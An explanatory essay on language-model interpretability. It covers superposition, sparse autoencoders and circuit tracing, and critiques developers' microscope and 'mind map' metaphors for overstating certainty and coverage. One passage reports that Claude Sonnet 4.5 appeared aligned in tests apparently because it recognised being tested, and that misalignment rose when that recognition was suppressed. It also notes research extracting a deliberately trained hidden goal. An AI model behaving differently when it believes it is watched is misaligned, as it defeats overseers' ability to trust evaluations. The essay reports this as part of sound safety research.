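# Biology, neuroscience and microscope metaphors in AI developers' accounts of language model internals

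## What developers see inside a language model, and how to test a metaphor

Interpretability research studies what AI systems compute internally and how that computation leads to their behaviour. Much recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and a good part of it comes from the companies that build them. These companies often publish a finding twice, as a technical paper and as an explainer for readers outside the field. The explainers rely on metaphors. Developers have compared their methods to microscopes and MRI scanners, their results to maps of a mind, and the models to living organisms. Since July 2026, they have also compared part of one model to the "global workspace" described in a theory of human consciousness.

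People want such comparisons because of how developers make language models. Someone who writes a spreadsheet program knows what each part is for because they put it there. With a language model, people specify how it learns but not what it learns, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Developers begin with a network of simple mathematical operations whose connection strengths, called parameters, start out random. They give it text and have it predict the next word, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. After trillions of repetitions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, developers have had about as much to do with the result as a gardener has with the inner workings of a tomato plant.

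The finished model has billions or even trillions of parameters, which stay fixed while people use it. Activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one run of computation through the network's layers, called a forward pass, which produces a new set of activations. Developers can record all the activations, but the numbers have no labels. Quanta Magazine compares the record to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers are still not an explanation.

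### Superposition, features and sparse autoencoders

The natural place to look for labels is in single neurons, the units whose outputs make up the activations. In some image-recognition networks, researchers have found neurons that respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where most are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic and Harvard, proposed an explanation called superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept corresponds to a direction across many neurons rather than to a single neuron.

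For example, suppose training has to fit three concepts, say bridges, court cases and apostrophes, into two neurons. If the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with each concept's direction 120 degrees from the other two. To read a concept back, one measures how far the activations point in its direction and sets any negative result to zero.

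| Concepts in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading: bridges | Reading: court cases | Reading: apostrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Court cases | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Apostrophes | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bridges and court cases | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two neurons can represent three concepts without error as long as the concepts appear one at a time. When two appear together, each is recovered at half strength. When all three do, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as for a text that contains none of them. Superposition is therefore useful only if concepts are sparse (seldom present), as most are in language. The table also shows why single neurons are misleading, because neuron 1 has the same value, −0.5, for court cases and apostrophes.

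Real models have thousands of neurons in a layer, and the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so there is room for many extra concepts. It is less clear how tidily real models use that room. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Theorists have since studied how wide a layer must be for anyone to read the overlapping concepts back. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews their answers, which depend heavily on the method of reading.

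Researchers call such a direction a feature when it recurs across contexts and they can match it to a concept, but they have no settled definition of the word. Elhage and colleagues decided against defining features as concepts that people understand, because a network may well contain something useful for which people have no concept. Their working definition was a property of the input that would reliably have a dedicated neuron in a large enough network, and they conceded that this was slightly circular.

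To find features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each set of activations out of a few entries from a long list of candidate directions, the "dictionary"; hence the name "dictionary learning" for the approach. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimise this quantity:

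$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |c_i|, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

The activations are *x*, and *x̂* is the rebuilt version. Each *f* is one direction in the dictionary, and *c* is how strongly it is active. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps the solution sparse, since every active feature adds to it, and researchers set its weight with α. In the triangle example, rebuilding the court-case activations along the axes of the two neurons takes 0.5 of one and 0.87 of the other, for a penalty of 1.37α. If the dictionary contains the triangle's own direction for court cases, one feature at strength 1 rebuilds them equally well with a penalty of α, so training tends towards the triangle's directions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same two-part objective.

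Researchers choose the value of α. A larger α gives fewer active features and a poorer reconstruction, and some of the original is always lost. Researchers also set the size of the dictionary before training starts. If they make it twice as long as a layer of 512 numbers, it has 1,024 entries, however many concepts the model contains. The number of features they count therefore depends partly on the dictionary size they chose.

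The features also come without names, and any label given to one is a hypothesis. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, describe each feature from samples of text on which it was active. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other samples, and the feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. They printed the results for the first five features in one layer, an arbitrary selection. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, legal terms and court cases 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11, which means the predicted activity tended to be slightly higher where the actual activity was lower. On average, features scored well above single neurons in the early layers but only slightly above them in the last.

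### Circuits, interventions and three grades of evidence

A list of features doesn't explain how the model gets from a prompt to an answer. To explain that, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of features or other components together with the connections through which they produce an output. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a well-known example, in which a model that receives the sequence "ABABA" continues it with "B". Some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, locate an earlier "A", and others pick up the token that came after it. A full account would also have to cover how the model detects that the sequence repeats and how it turns the retrieved "B" into a prediction. In 2025 Anthropic traced longer circuits in a replacement model, a more readable substitute for part of the original, and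 drew them as diagrams called attribution graphs.

Researchers check such accounts by strengthening, suppressing or swapping an internal pattern and seeing whether the output changes. Cunningham and colleagues did this with a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and the model has to name the person Alice gives a snack to. They ran the model on a second version with Vanessa in Bob's place, stored the values of the features, and inserted some of them into the run on the original sentence. The predictions moved towards those for the Vanessa version, with fewer edits than an older statistical method of dividing up the activations needed. In another test, they removed a feature that was active on apostrophes. This mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, which is the token one would expect after "let'". The feature was not active on all apostrophes. The researchers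 found a separate one for "we'll" and "they'll", and another for "don't" and "won't".

Correlation, intervention and general explanation are different grades of evidence, and much of the trouble with public accounts comes from treating them as the same. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the difference with refusal, which is when a model declines a harmful request. If researchers find a pattern of activation in one layer that is present when the model refuses and absent when it complies, they can conclude that refusal can be detected from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier part of the network could be producing both the pattern and the refusal. Correlations are also easy to find. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early studies, because they lacked a proper baseline, seemed to extract more linguistic information from random numbers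 than from the representations of a trained network.

If the researchers now replace the pattern and the rate of refusals changes, they have shown that intervening there affects refusals under the conditions they tested. This is a much stronger result, but it does not show that the pattern is *the* mechanism of refusal, or guarantee the same effect against a trick nobody has tried yet. Edits to models have also had surprising results. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have switched off one component and seen others take over its function, and have changed a model's knowledge of a fact by editing a different place from where the evidence indicated it was stored.

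A general explanation has to hold for prompts that the researchers did not use to find it, and it has to rule out rival explanations of the same results. Joshi and colleagues put a narrower question at the top of their scale, which is what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with. A correct answer covers only a single forward pass. In their assessment, sparse autoencoders and automatic labels by themselves supply correlations, and the usual search for circuits supplies interventions, but the conclusions researchers want to draw often require stronger evidence. They also point to a finding that automatic labels can score highly on random structure. Weaker grades of evidence can still be useful, since a correlation may be enough for a monitoring tool. But a claim such as "this feature is how the model refuses" requires more evidence than a label and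 a successful edit provide.

### What a metaphor adds

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another that the reader already knows. The reader can transfer some properties of the familiar thing to the new one, but isn't told which. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated brochure for business customers, compares superposition to the alphabet. It says that most neurons, like most letters, mean nothing alone and take on meaning in combination. This part of the comparison works well. But a written word can be split exactly into its letters, whereas features in superposition interfere with one another and a sparse autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly. A reader who takes the comparison literally will expect a cleaner decoding than the method can deliver.

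Some metaphors become so familiar that people take them literally. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) quotes the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn on how a metaphor dies in this way, and "neuron" and "learning" are obvious candidates in AI. The paper also presents an argument, going back to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, that mental language can be justified by the predictions it allows. For example, we say that a bird knows the cat is coming and is afraid, and we correctly predict that it will fly off.

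The objection is older than language models. "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", published by the AI researcher Drew McDermott in April 1976, ridicules three mistakes, according to Ireson-Paine's summary of the same title. One is naming parts of a program after what the programmer would like them to do, and McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

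In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) revived and widened McDermott's warning. She quotes a lead researcher on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, who said that only near the end of a match had AlphaGo "thought it would win". She allows that experts may mean such phrases as shorthand, but argues that the shorthand can mislead the public and the press, and can shape how experts think about their systems without their noticing. She supports this with quotations rather than experiments on readers, so her claim about influence is plausible but unproven. McDermott's point is stronger because it rests on logic. A name is not evidence of what a system can do, however capable the system is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still applies this point to phrases like "artificial brain", and recommends that writers describe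 the particular capacities a system has shown.

Interpretability researchers are well placed to follow McDermott's advice. In the study by Cunningham and colleagues, each feature had a number before it had a description. The feature for the letter W, for example, was 1-0002. Anyone can replace the description with the number and ask what the experiments established about 1-0002.

### Certainty, agency and coverage

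The metaphors in developers' explainers can go wrong in three ways, and a reader can check for each by asking one question. Anthropic's brochure is the test case here.

*Certainty* is how settled the findings are, judged by whether the researchers observed a pattern, changed it, or used it to predict cases they had not yet seen. Anthropic reports observing and changing one feature, which was active on prompts about the Golden Gate Bridge and, when amplified, made Claude bring up the bridge in reply to almost anything. For the features grouped under "inner conflict", the brochure reports only the grouping. It compares the whole method to the MRI and EEG scans of neuroscience, and the comparison applies equally to the well-tested feature and the others.

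*Agency* is how far a writer presents the model as thinking and intending. To test it, a reader can ask what the researchers measured that the mental word stands for. Anthropic writes that "the model understands the concepts of 'hesitation detection' and 'competing tradeoffs'". Its researchers had patterns of activation to which they could attach those labels. Replacing "understands" with "contains patterns that we have labelled" would preserve all of the sentence's evidence but make it much less interesting. Elsewhere the brochure is more careful, putting "thinking" in quotation marks and saying that the company can work it out only "to some limited degree".

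*Coverage* is how much of the model the researchers examined. To judge it, a reader needs to know who picked the examples, and from how many features and prompts. The brochure mentions "many millions of features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, but it gives no total for comparison and describes only a handful. The choice of examples matters as much as the count, because a reader who has seen only the Golden Gate Bridge feature can't tell whether it is typical. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that the features in prominent demonstrations may not be representative, since many others have no straightforward description.

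## The microscope metaphor at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The microscope metaphor became prominent in research on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who worked at OpenAI, proposed studying neural networks the way early microscopists studied living tissue, one small part at a time. Most of their examples came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They argued that microscopes had made zoology more precise and had also given scientists a new thing to study, the cell. They wondered whether images of single neurons might do something similar for deep learning, on a more modest scale.

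### Schwann's three claims

Olah and colleagues set out their programme as three claims, modelled on the three that Theodor Schwann made in 1839 in an early statement of cell theory.

| | Schwann on cells | Olah and colleagues on neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cell is the basic unit of living things | Features are the basic unit of networks and correspond to directions |
| 2 | A cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms | Weights connect features into circuits |
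| 3 | Cells form freely, much as crystals do | Similar features and circuits form in different models (universality) |

Biologists still accept Schwann's first two claims. Olah and colleagues brought up his "horribly wrong" idea about crystals on purpose, because they thought a strong version of a belief was worth stating even if it might turn out to be false. They called their own claims "deliberately speculative". The comparison doesn't predict which of their claims will fail, since Schwann's mistake about the origin of cells has no bearing on universality. But in making it, they concede that people can see a real structure through a microscope and still have the wrong theory of it.

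They also acknowledged that their evidence was uneven. It was strongest for InceptionV1's curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. When the researchers generated images to maximize such a neuron's activity, they got curves. The photographs that activated it most contained curves at the expected angle, and when they rotated those photographs, its activity faded and the detector for the next angle became active. The weights leading into the neuron could be read as a method for finding curves, and later neurons that used its output detected circles, spirals and similar shapes. Finally, the researchers set weights by hand according to their explanation, and the result behaved much like the original, which would be unlikely if the explanation were wrong. Even so, they couldn't rule out that something else occasionally activated the neurons, and they didn't understand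 the role of many smaller weights.

For universality they had only "anecdotal" evidence, a couple of simple features that recurred in different image networks. They again used biology to explain why universality matters. If every species had its own kinds of organelles and proteins, biologists might give up on cells in general and study a few important species. If universality is false, interpretability researchers would likewise have to pick a few models that matter to society and hope developers stop changing them every year.

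The essay itself reported findings that complicated its claim about features. One InceptionV1 neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, that single connection effectively becomes 25 to untangle. The network also had a clean car detector in one layer but spread the car feature over neurons that mostly detected dogs in the next, which Olah and colleagues called superposition. Such mixed neurons are the norm in large language models, so the single neuron has turned out to be a poor thing to put under a microscope. The claim still held because it defined features as directions, which can span many neurons.

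The essay closes with Robert Hooke. Olah and colleagues say that microscopes had languished for around fifty years until Hooke published *Micrographia*, which contained the first picture of a cell. They argue that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result, so interpretability researchers need not worry that their work is too qualitative to count as science. This is reasonable, but Hooke's discovery is a well-known success, and Schwann's mistaken claim that cells form like crystals was also qualitative.

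### From a library of neurons to an instrument that learns

A month later, OpenAI released a tool called Microscope (InfoQ, 2020). It resembled a library of prepared slides more than a microscope, with ready-made images of every significant layer and neuron in several well-known vision networks. OpenAI's *Microscope* announcement gives the number of networks as eight in one place and nine in another. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning* reports nine networks and millions of images. OpenAI called the networks "model organisms", biologists' term for species, such as the fruit fly, that many laboratories study.

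Microscope's main purpose was to let researchers check one another's claims. OpenAI gave the example of someone who says that neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 detects cars and gets its input from a wheel detector and a window detector. Each of the three neurons had its own web address, so a sceptic could look at them in seconds. Microscope's coverage was good, since visitors could also see the neurons that nobody had chosen for an essay, including the baffling ones. OpenAI wrote about neurons and detectors without suggesting that the networks were thinking. Many of the images were synthetic pictures that an optimisation procedure had produced to make a neuron respond, not photographs of anything inside the network. They are evidence of what can activate the neuron, but visitors still had to work out what it does.

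By 2024 the metaphor had moved to language models and a different instrument, the sparse autoencoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) announcement describes sparse autoencoders as "a kind of 'microscope'" that lets researchers see inside a language model. The company had trained more than 400 of them, with more than 30 million features in total, and released them for free with an online demonstration. They covered every layer and sublayer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, the company's family of open models. According to the technical paper, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the release also included autoencoders for selected layers of a 27-billion-parameter version.

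The autoencoders that served as the microscope had hundreds of billions of parameters in total, more than the language model they were used to examine. Training them took about 15% of the computing power used to train the 9-billion-parameter model. The researchers also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, which Google DeepMind compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

The total of 30 million features depends on the dictionary sizes the researchers chose, so it is not an inventory of what Gemma 2 has learned. The 400 autoencoders average about 75,000 entries each, and a concept that persists through the network can appear in the dictionaries for several layers. Google DeepMind acknowledges in a parenthesis that many of the features probably overlap.

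A glass lens also doesn't learn what to show, whereas a sparse autoencoder does, and its training leaves marks on the picture. Suppose a concept is present at strength 1 and the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. With the training objective that Cunningham and colleagues used, reporting the concept at strength *c* costs

$$(1 - c)^2 + \alpha c,$$

which is lowest at *c* = 1 − α/2. If α is 0.2, the autoencoder reports 0.9 even though the true value is 1. The penalty that keeps the picture sparse also dims everything in it. Google DeepMind used a newer design, JumpReLU, to get a better balance between detecting which features are present and estimating how strong they are. It sets readings below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone.

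The researchers worded the 2024 announcement fairly cautiously. They put "microscope" in quotation marks, "hope" that an autoencoder does its job best by finding the features the model really uses, and describe a feature active on "hot cakes" and "knock their socks off" as "apparently" related to idioms. They are less careful about implying agency, writing that a language model will "consider" relativity when someone asks about Einstein.

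### Testing the microscope

Researchers can test a microscope on an object whose structure they already know. They have no such language model, so for much of 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team judged its autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed the activations and how few features they needed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a blog post from late 2025, the team called this a significant tactical error. Perfect reconstruction would have been informative but was unrealistic, and nobody could say what a reduction in error meant if some error remained.

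The team learned far more from tasks with a measurable outcome, where it could compare autoencoders with simpler tools. The usual rival is a linear probe. To build one for harmful intent, say, researchers collect prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless and record the activations *x* for each. They then fit a list of weights *w* and a threshold *b* so that

$$w \cdot x > b$$

for the harmful prompts and not for the others. A sparse-autoencoder probe does the same with feature strengths in place of raw activations, and may use only a few of them. The team expected the version with features to cope better with prompts unlike those in its training set, because a classifier that people can interpret ought to be more robust. By and large, this seems to have been false. Results were similarly poor on "unlearning", the removal of particular knowledge from a model. The team then gave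 research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It didn't consider the method useless, but thought its usefulness too small to justify the effort that the field was putting into it.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a peer-reviewed study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Two of the five researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had worked on Gemma Scope. The team looked for settings in which features should give a probe an advantage. In every setting they tried, probes on features did worse than ordinary logistic regression when averaged over many datasets. Features at first seemed to help with finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without an autoencoder could do about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say they had wanted the autoencoders to do better. They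 recall that promising results repeatedly misled them, and that the improvements vanished whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

A sparse autoencoder's features could be real even if it loses to a probe, because the probe is trained on labelled examples of the concept that researchers want to detect, while the autoencoder learns its dictionary without any information about which concepts they will look for. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether autoencoders find real features. They used a synthetic setup in which they knew all the true features, as researchers don't with language models, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. How far this result applies to real models depends on how closely the setup resembles them, but it counts against the hope that Google DeepMind expressed in 2024.

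Autoencoders do help researchers find things to investigate, which is roughly how Hooke used his microscope. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that they are "pretty great" when researchers don't know what is going on in a model and want hypotheses, but that they work less well than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. According to the team's post, autoencoders helped to find internal patterns that distinguish people and things a model has facts about from those it doesn't, and were used to extract a goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The microscope metaphor misleads mainly when readers assume that whatever an autoencoder shows is already an established fact.

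### Judging by use

Google DeepMind's team concluded more broadly that researchers should judge interpretability work by whether it helps with an objective task. It called this a "proxy task" because it stands in for the problems of future systems. Its favourite example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a misalignment rate of 0% in Anthropic's safety tests, apparently because it had become much better at telling tests from real use. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one like "you're in a test" and one about a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The misalignment rate rose to about 8%. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this one subtraction. The team also warns that in such work it is hard to be sure whether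 the behaviour changes because the model no longer detects the test or because the edit has a side effect.

Until then, many researchers had hoped to reverse-engineer models almost completely. Nanda has a more modest hope, according to the summary of a July 2025 interview by Rob Wiblin's podcast. He hopes to pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and fill the gaps with other methods. In *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that a test of usefulness selects the wrong work. The critic argues that interpretability methods have to compete with methods that skip the effort of studying a model's internals, and that the winning methods survive whether or not they produced any understanding.

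The objection is sound if the tasks only involve detecting or changing behaviour. But the team accepts tasks that test understanding, such as making a falsifiable prediction about the model or finding a hidden goal without being told what it is. Olah and colleagues had also asked for falsifiable predictions in 2020, when they wrote that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

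Less than three weeks after Nanda's talk, Google DeepMind released a much bigger microscope, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To make it, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. Besides sparse autoencoders, it contains transcoders, which imitate the computation of part of the network and so help researchers follow a process over several steps. The company also used a training technique that it says fixes certain flaws in the first version.

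Google DeepMind's language had grown stronger as its tools expanded. It writes that Gemma Scope 2 "acts as a microscope", now without quotation marks around the metaphor, and lets researchers "see what they're thinking about", where "they" are the models. Researchers see which features are active on particular tokens, and Google DeepMind could have described the evidence that way. The heading "Full coverage at scale" is accurate if it refers to layers and model sizes, since there is a tool for each. It doesn't mean that anyone has examined all the features or that the features account for everything the models do. To show why scale matters, Google DeepMind cites a 27-billion-parameter model that helped to discover a possible cancer treatment pathway, then notes that it did not train Gemma Scope 2 on that model. It leaves out its own team's finding that simpler tools work better for detecting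 a known concept.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* product page goes further, describing the tools as helping people to understand "the AI's thought process" and a feature as a detector that lights up "whenever" the AI recognises a specific concept. In 2024 the company had used the word "apparently" when describing a single feature. "Whenever" covers every text the model could process, but even Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe feature missed some apostrophes.

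### Changing the specimen

A microscopist with a blurred image can improve the lens or prepare a clearer specimen. In November 2025, OpenAI tried the equivalent of the second with language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model, about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept across many neurons.

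The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text equally well. When they instead froze the circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance collapsed.

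The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and 9 connections, and seeing it did not require training a second network. One component is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first component to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

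Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. The researchers proposed that the model averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02. They therefore predicted that a very long nested list would make the model close one bracket instead of two, and that an unmatched bracket in a comment would cause the opposite mistake. Both predictions were correct, and long lists caused the same error even in dense models of similar ability. The predictions could easily have failed, since the inputs had played no part in finding the circuit.

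Gao and colleagues were "confident" in their account of the quotation mark circuit and "reasonably confident" in that of the bracket circuit, but wrote only that they "believe" their account of a circuit that tracks a variable's type. They had picked these three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Their description of the bracket circuit leaves out 59 components. In other circuits, especially for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also did other things.

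OpenAI's explainer *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says the models have learned "to think in simpler, more traceable steps". "Traceable" is well supported, but "think" is too strong a word for matching quotation marks, and "compute" would have been enough. The forum version of the announcement, also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, openly acknowledges the gap between these models and the most powerful ones and calls the project "a very ambitious bet".

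The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce an interpretable frontier model or to explain an existing one completely. They suggest building a series of interpretable "model organisms" up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and hope that circuits found there will recur in larger models. This is the same universality claim made in 2020, and the evidence for it is still preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in small sparse models can be explained one by one, unlike those in dense models.

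Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to a dense one with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's component for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single mark where a double one belonged. A second test, on colons and line breaks, had a weaker effect. They point out that each bridge can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder. To study an existing dense model, they therefore had to return to the kind of instrument that Google DeepMind had been testing.

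### Learning about the world from a model

"Microscope AI" has a second meaning in AI safety: learning about the world by studying what a trained model has learned, instead of having the model give advice or act. In this sense, the model is the microscope through which researchers study the world. The "AI microscope" that Anthropic presented in 2025 follows the more common usage, in which researchers examine the model itself.

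Olah and colleagues mention this hope in *Zoom In* and give a small example. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. They seem to help find the edges of objects, especially in photographs with an out-of-focus background. The researchers had not anticipated this feature, and some neuroscientists told them it might be worth looking for in animals. Learning about the world in this way requires more certainty than studying the model does. Researchers have to establish that the network contains the pattern, and then that the pattern reflects something outside the network rather than a quirk of its training.

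## "Mapping the mind": Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024

In May 2024, Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model already in public use, and called the result a map. Shortly afterwards, Google DeepMind called its own sparse autoencoders a kind of microscope. Calling the result a map is the stronger claim, because a map covers a territory rather than showing a small part of it in detail, and two competent surveyors of the same territory should produce much the same map.

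Anthropic's explainer, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, first describes the work as "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". It later calls the result "a rough conceptual map" of the model's internal states halfway through its computation. In the last paragraph before the link to the paper, Anthropic adds that the features it found are a small subset of the concepts the model learned, and that finding all of them in the same way would take far more computation than training the model did. The technical paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges in its abstract that its set of features is incomplete.

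### Features and their neighbours

Templeton and colleagues recorded activations only at the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They trained three sparse autoencoders on these activations, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

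To get from a list of features to a map, the researchers needed distances. They used the cosine similarity between the directions of two features:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{f_1 \cdot f_2}{\lVert f_1 \rVert \, \lVert f_2 \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For any two concepts in the triangle of bridges, court cases and apostrophes, it is −0.5. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and the Médoc wine region and the Isle of Skye further still. The explainer lists some less obvious neighbours, including the Golden State Warriors basketball team and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco.

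The distances are the best-founded part of the metaphor, because they are measured and roughly match how closely people would say the concepts are related. The pictures are less exact. The paper's interactive map uses UMAP to draw data with many dimensions on a flat page, and no flat drawing can preserve all the distances.

Anthropic's public explainer presents the map of "inner conflict" features with somewhat less uncertainty than the paper does. Templeton and colleagues write that this neighbourhood "does not cleanly separate out into clusters", although its regions have different themes, with trade-offs and legal conflict in one part and guilt and reluctance in another. The explainer's caption for the same neighbourhood lists "clusters" for trade-offs, romantic struggles, conflicting allegiances and catch-22s. In the explainer, Anthropic also suggests that this arrangement of concepts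 "might be the origin of Claude's excellent ability to make analogies and metaphors". The researchers did not test this, though they could have disturbed the arrangement and checked whether the model's analogies got worse.

### How certain the labels are

In the explainer's second sentence, Anthropic claims to have "identified how millions of concepts are represented inside Claude Sonnet", but nobody looked at millions of features. Templeton and colleagues write that there were too many to inspect them all, and they searched mainly by giving the model a prompt about a topic and seeing which features were most active.

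The researchers tested four features in detail, choosing ones with straightforward interpretations. For each, they had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rate about a thousand passages on which the feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match with the label). Passages that strongly activated a feature fitted its label well. Weak activity was less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was slightly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had more trouble testing whether a feature is active on all the text that fits its label. They did find that the bridge feature was the most active one on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of the several languages they checked.

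For a fairer sample, the researchers drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random. Claude 3 Opus described each one and predicted its activity, much as in the test by Cunningham and colleagues. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. This is good evidence that a typical feature is easier to interpret than a typical neuron, but it doesn't establish that millions of labels are correct.

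The two documents differ most on whether the features are the model's own concepts or products of the method. In the explainer, Anthropic concludes from its interventions that the features are probably part of how the model itself represents the world. In the paper's abstract, the researchers say they "lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations". The statements are compatible, since something can be likely without a rigorous test, but the explainer includes only the encouraging one.

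A map of features also doesn't show which ones matter for a given answer. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then removed the active features one at a time to see which removals made "Sacramento" less likely. The five with the largest effects represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and his team, the Lakers. These weren't the most active features, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th by strength, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. The researchers call the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps at this layer.

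### How much of the model is on the map

The size of a dictionary is a poor measure of coverage, because many of its features may never activate. Templeton and colleagues called a feature "dead" if it was not active on any of 10 million sampled tokens.

| Dictionary | Entries | Dead | Active (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Medium | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
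| Large | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the smallest but only about 11 times as many active ones. A "dead" feature may still be active occasionally. If a concept turns up once in 100 million tokens, a sample of 10 million will miss it about nine times out of ten, so a working feature for it could look dead.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found "over 30 million features" in Claude 3 Sonnet. This matches the total number of entries in the largest dictionary, but only about 12 million of those were active. The active entries in all three dictionaries add up to only about 15.5 million, even with duplicates counted.

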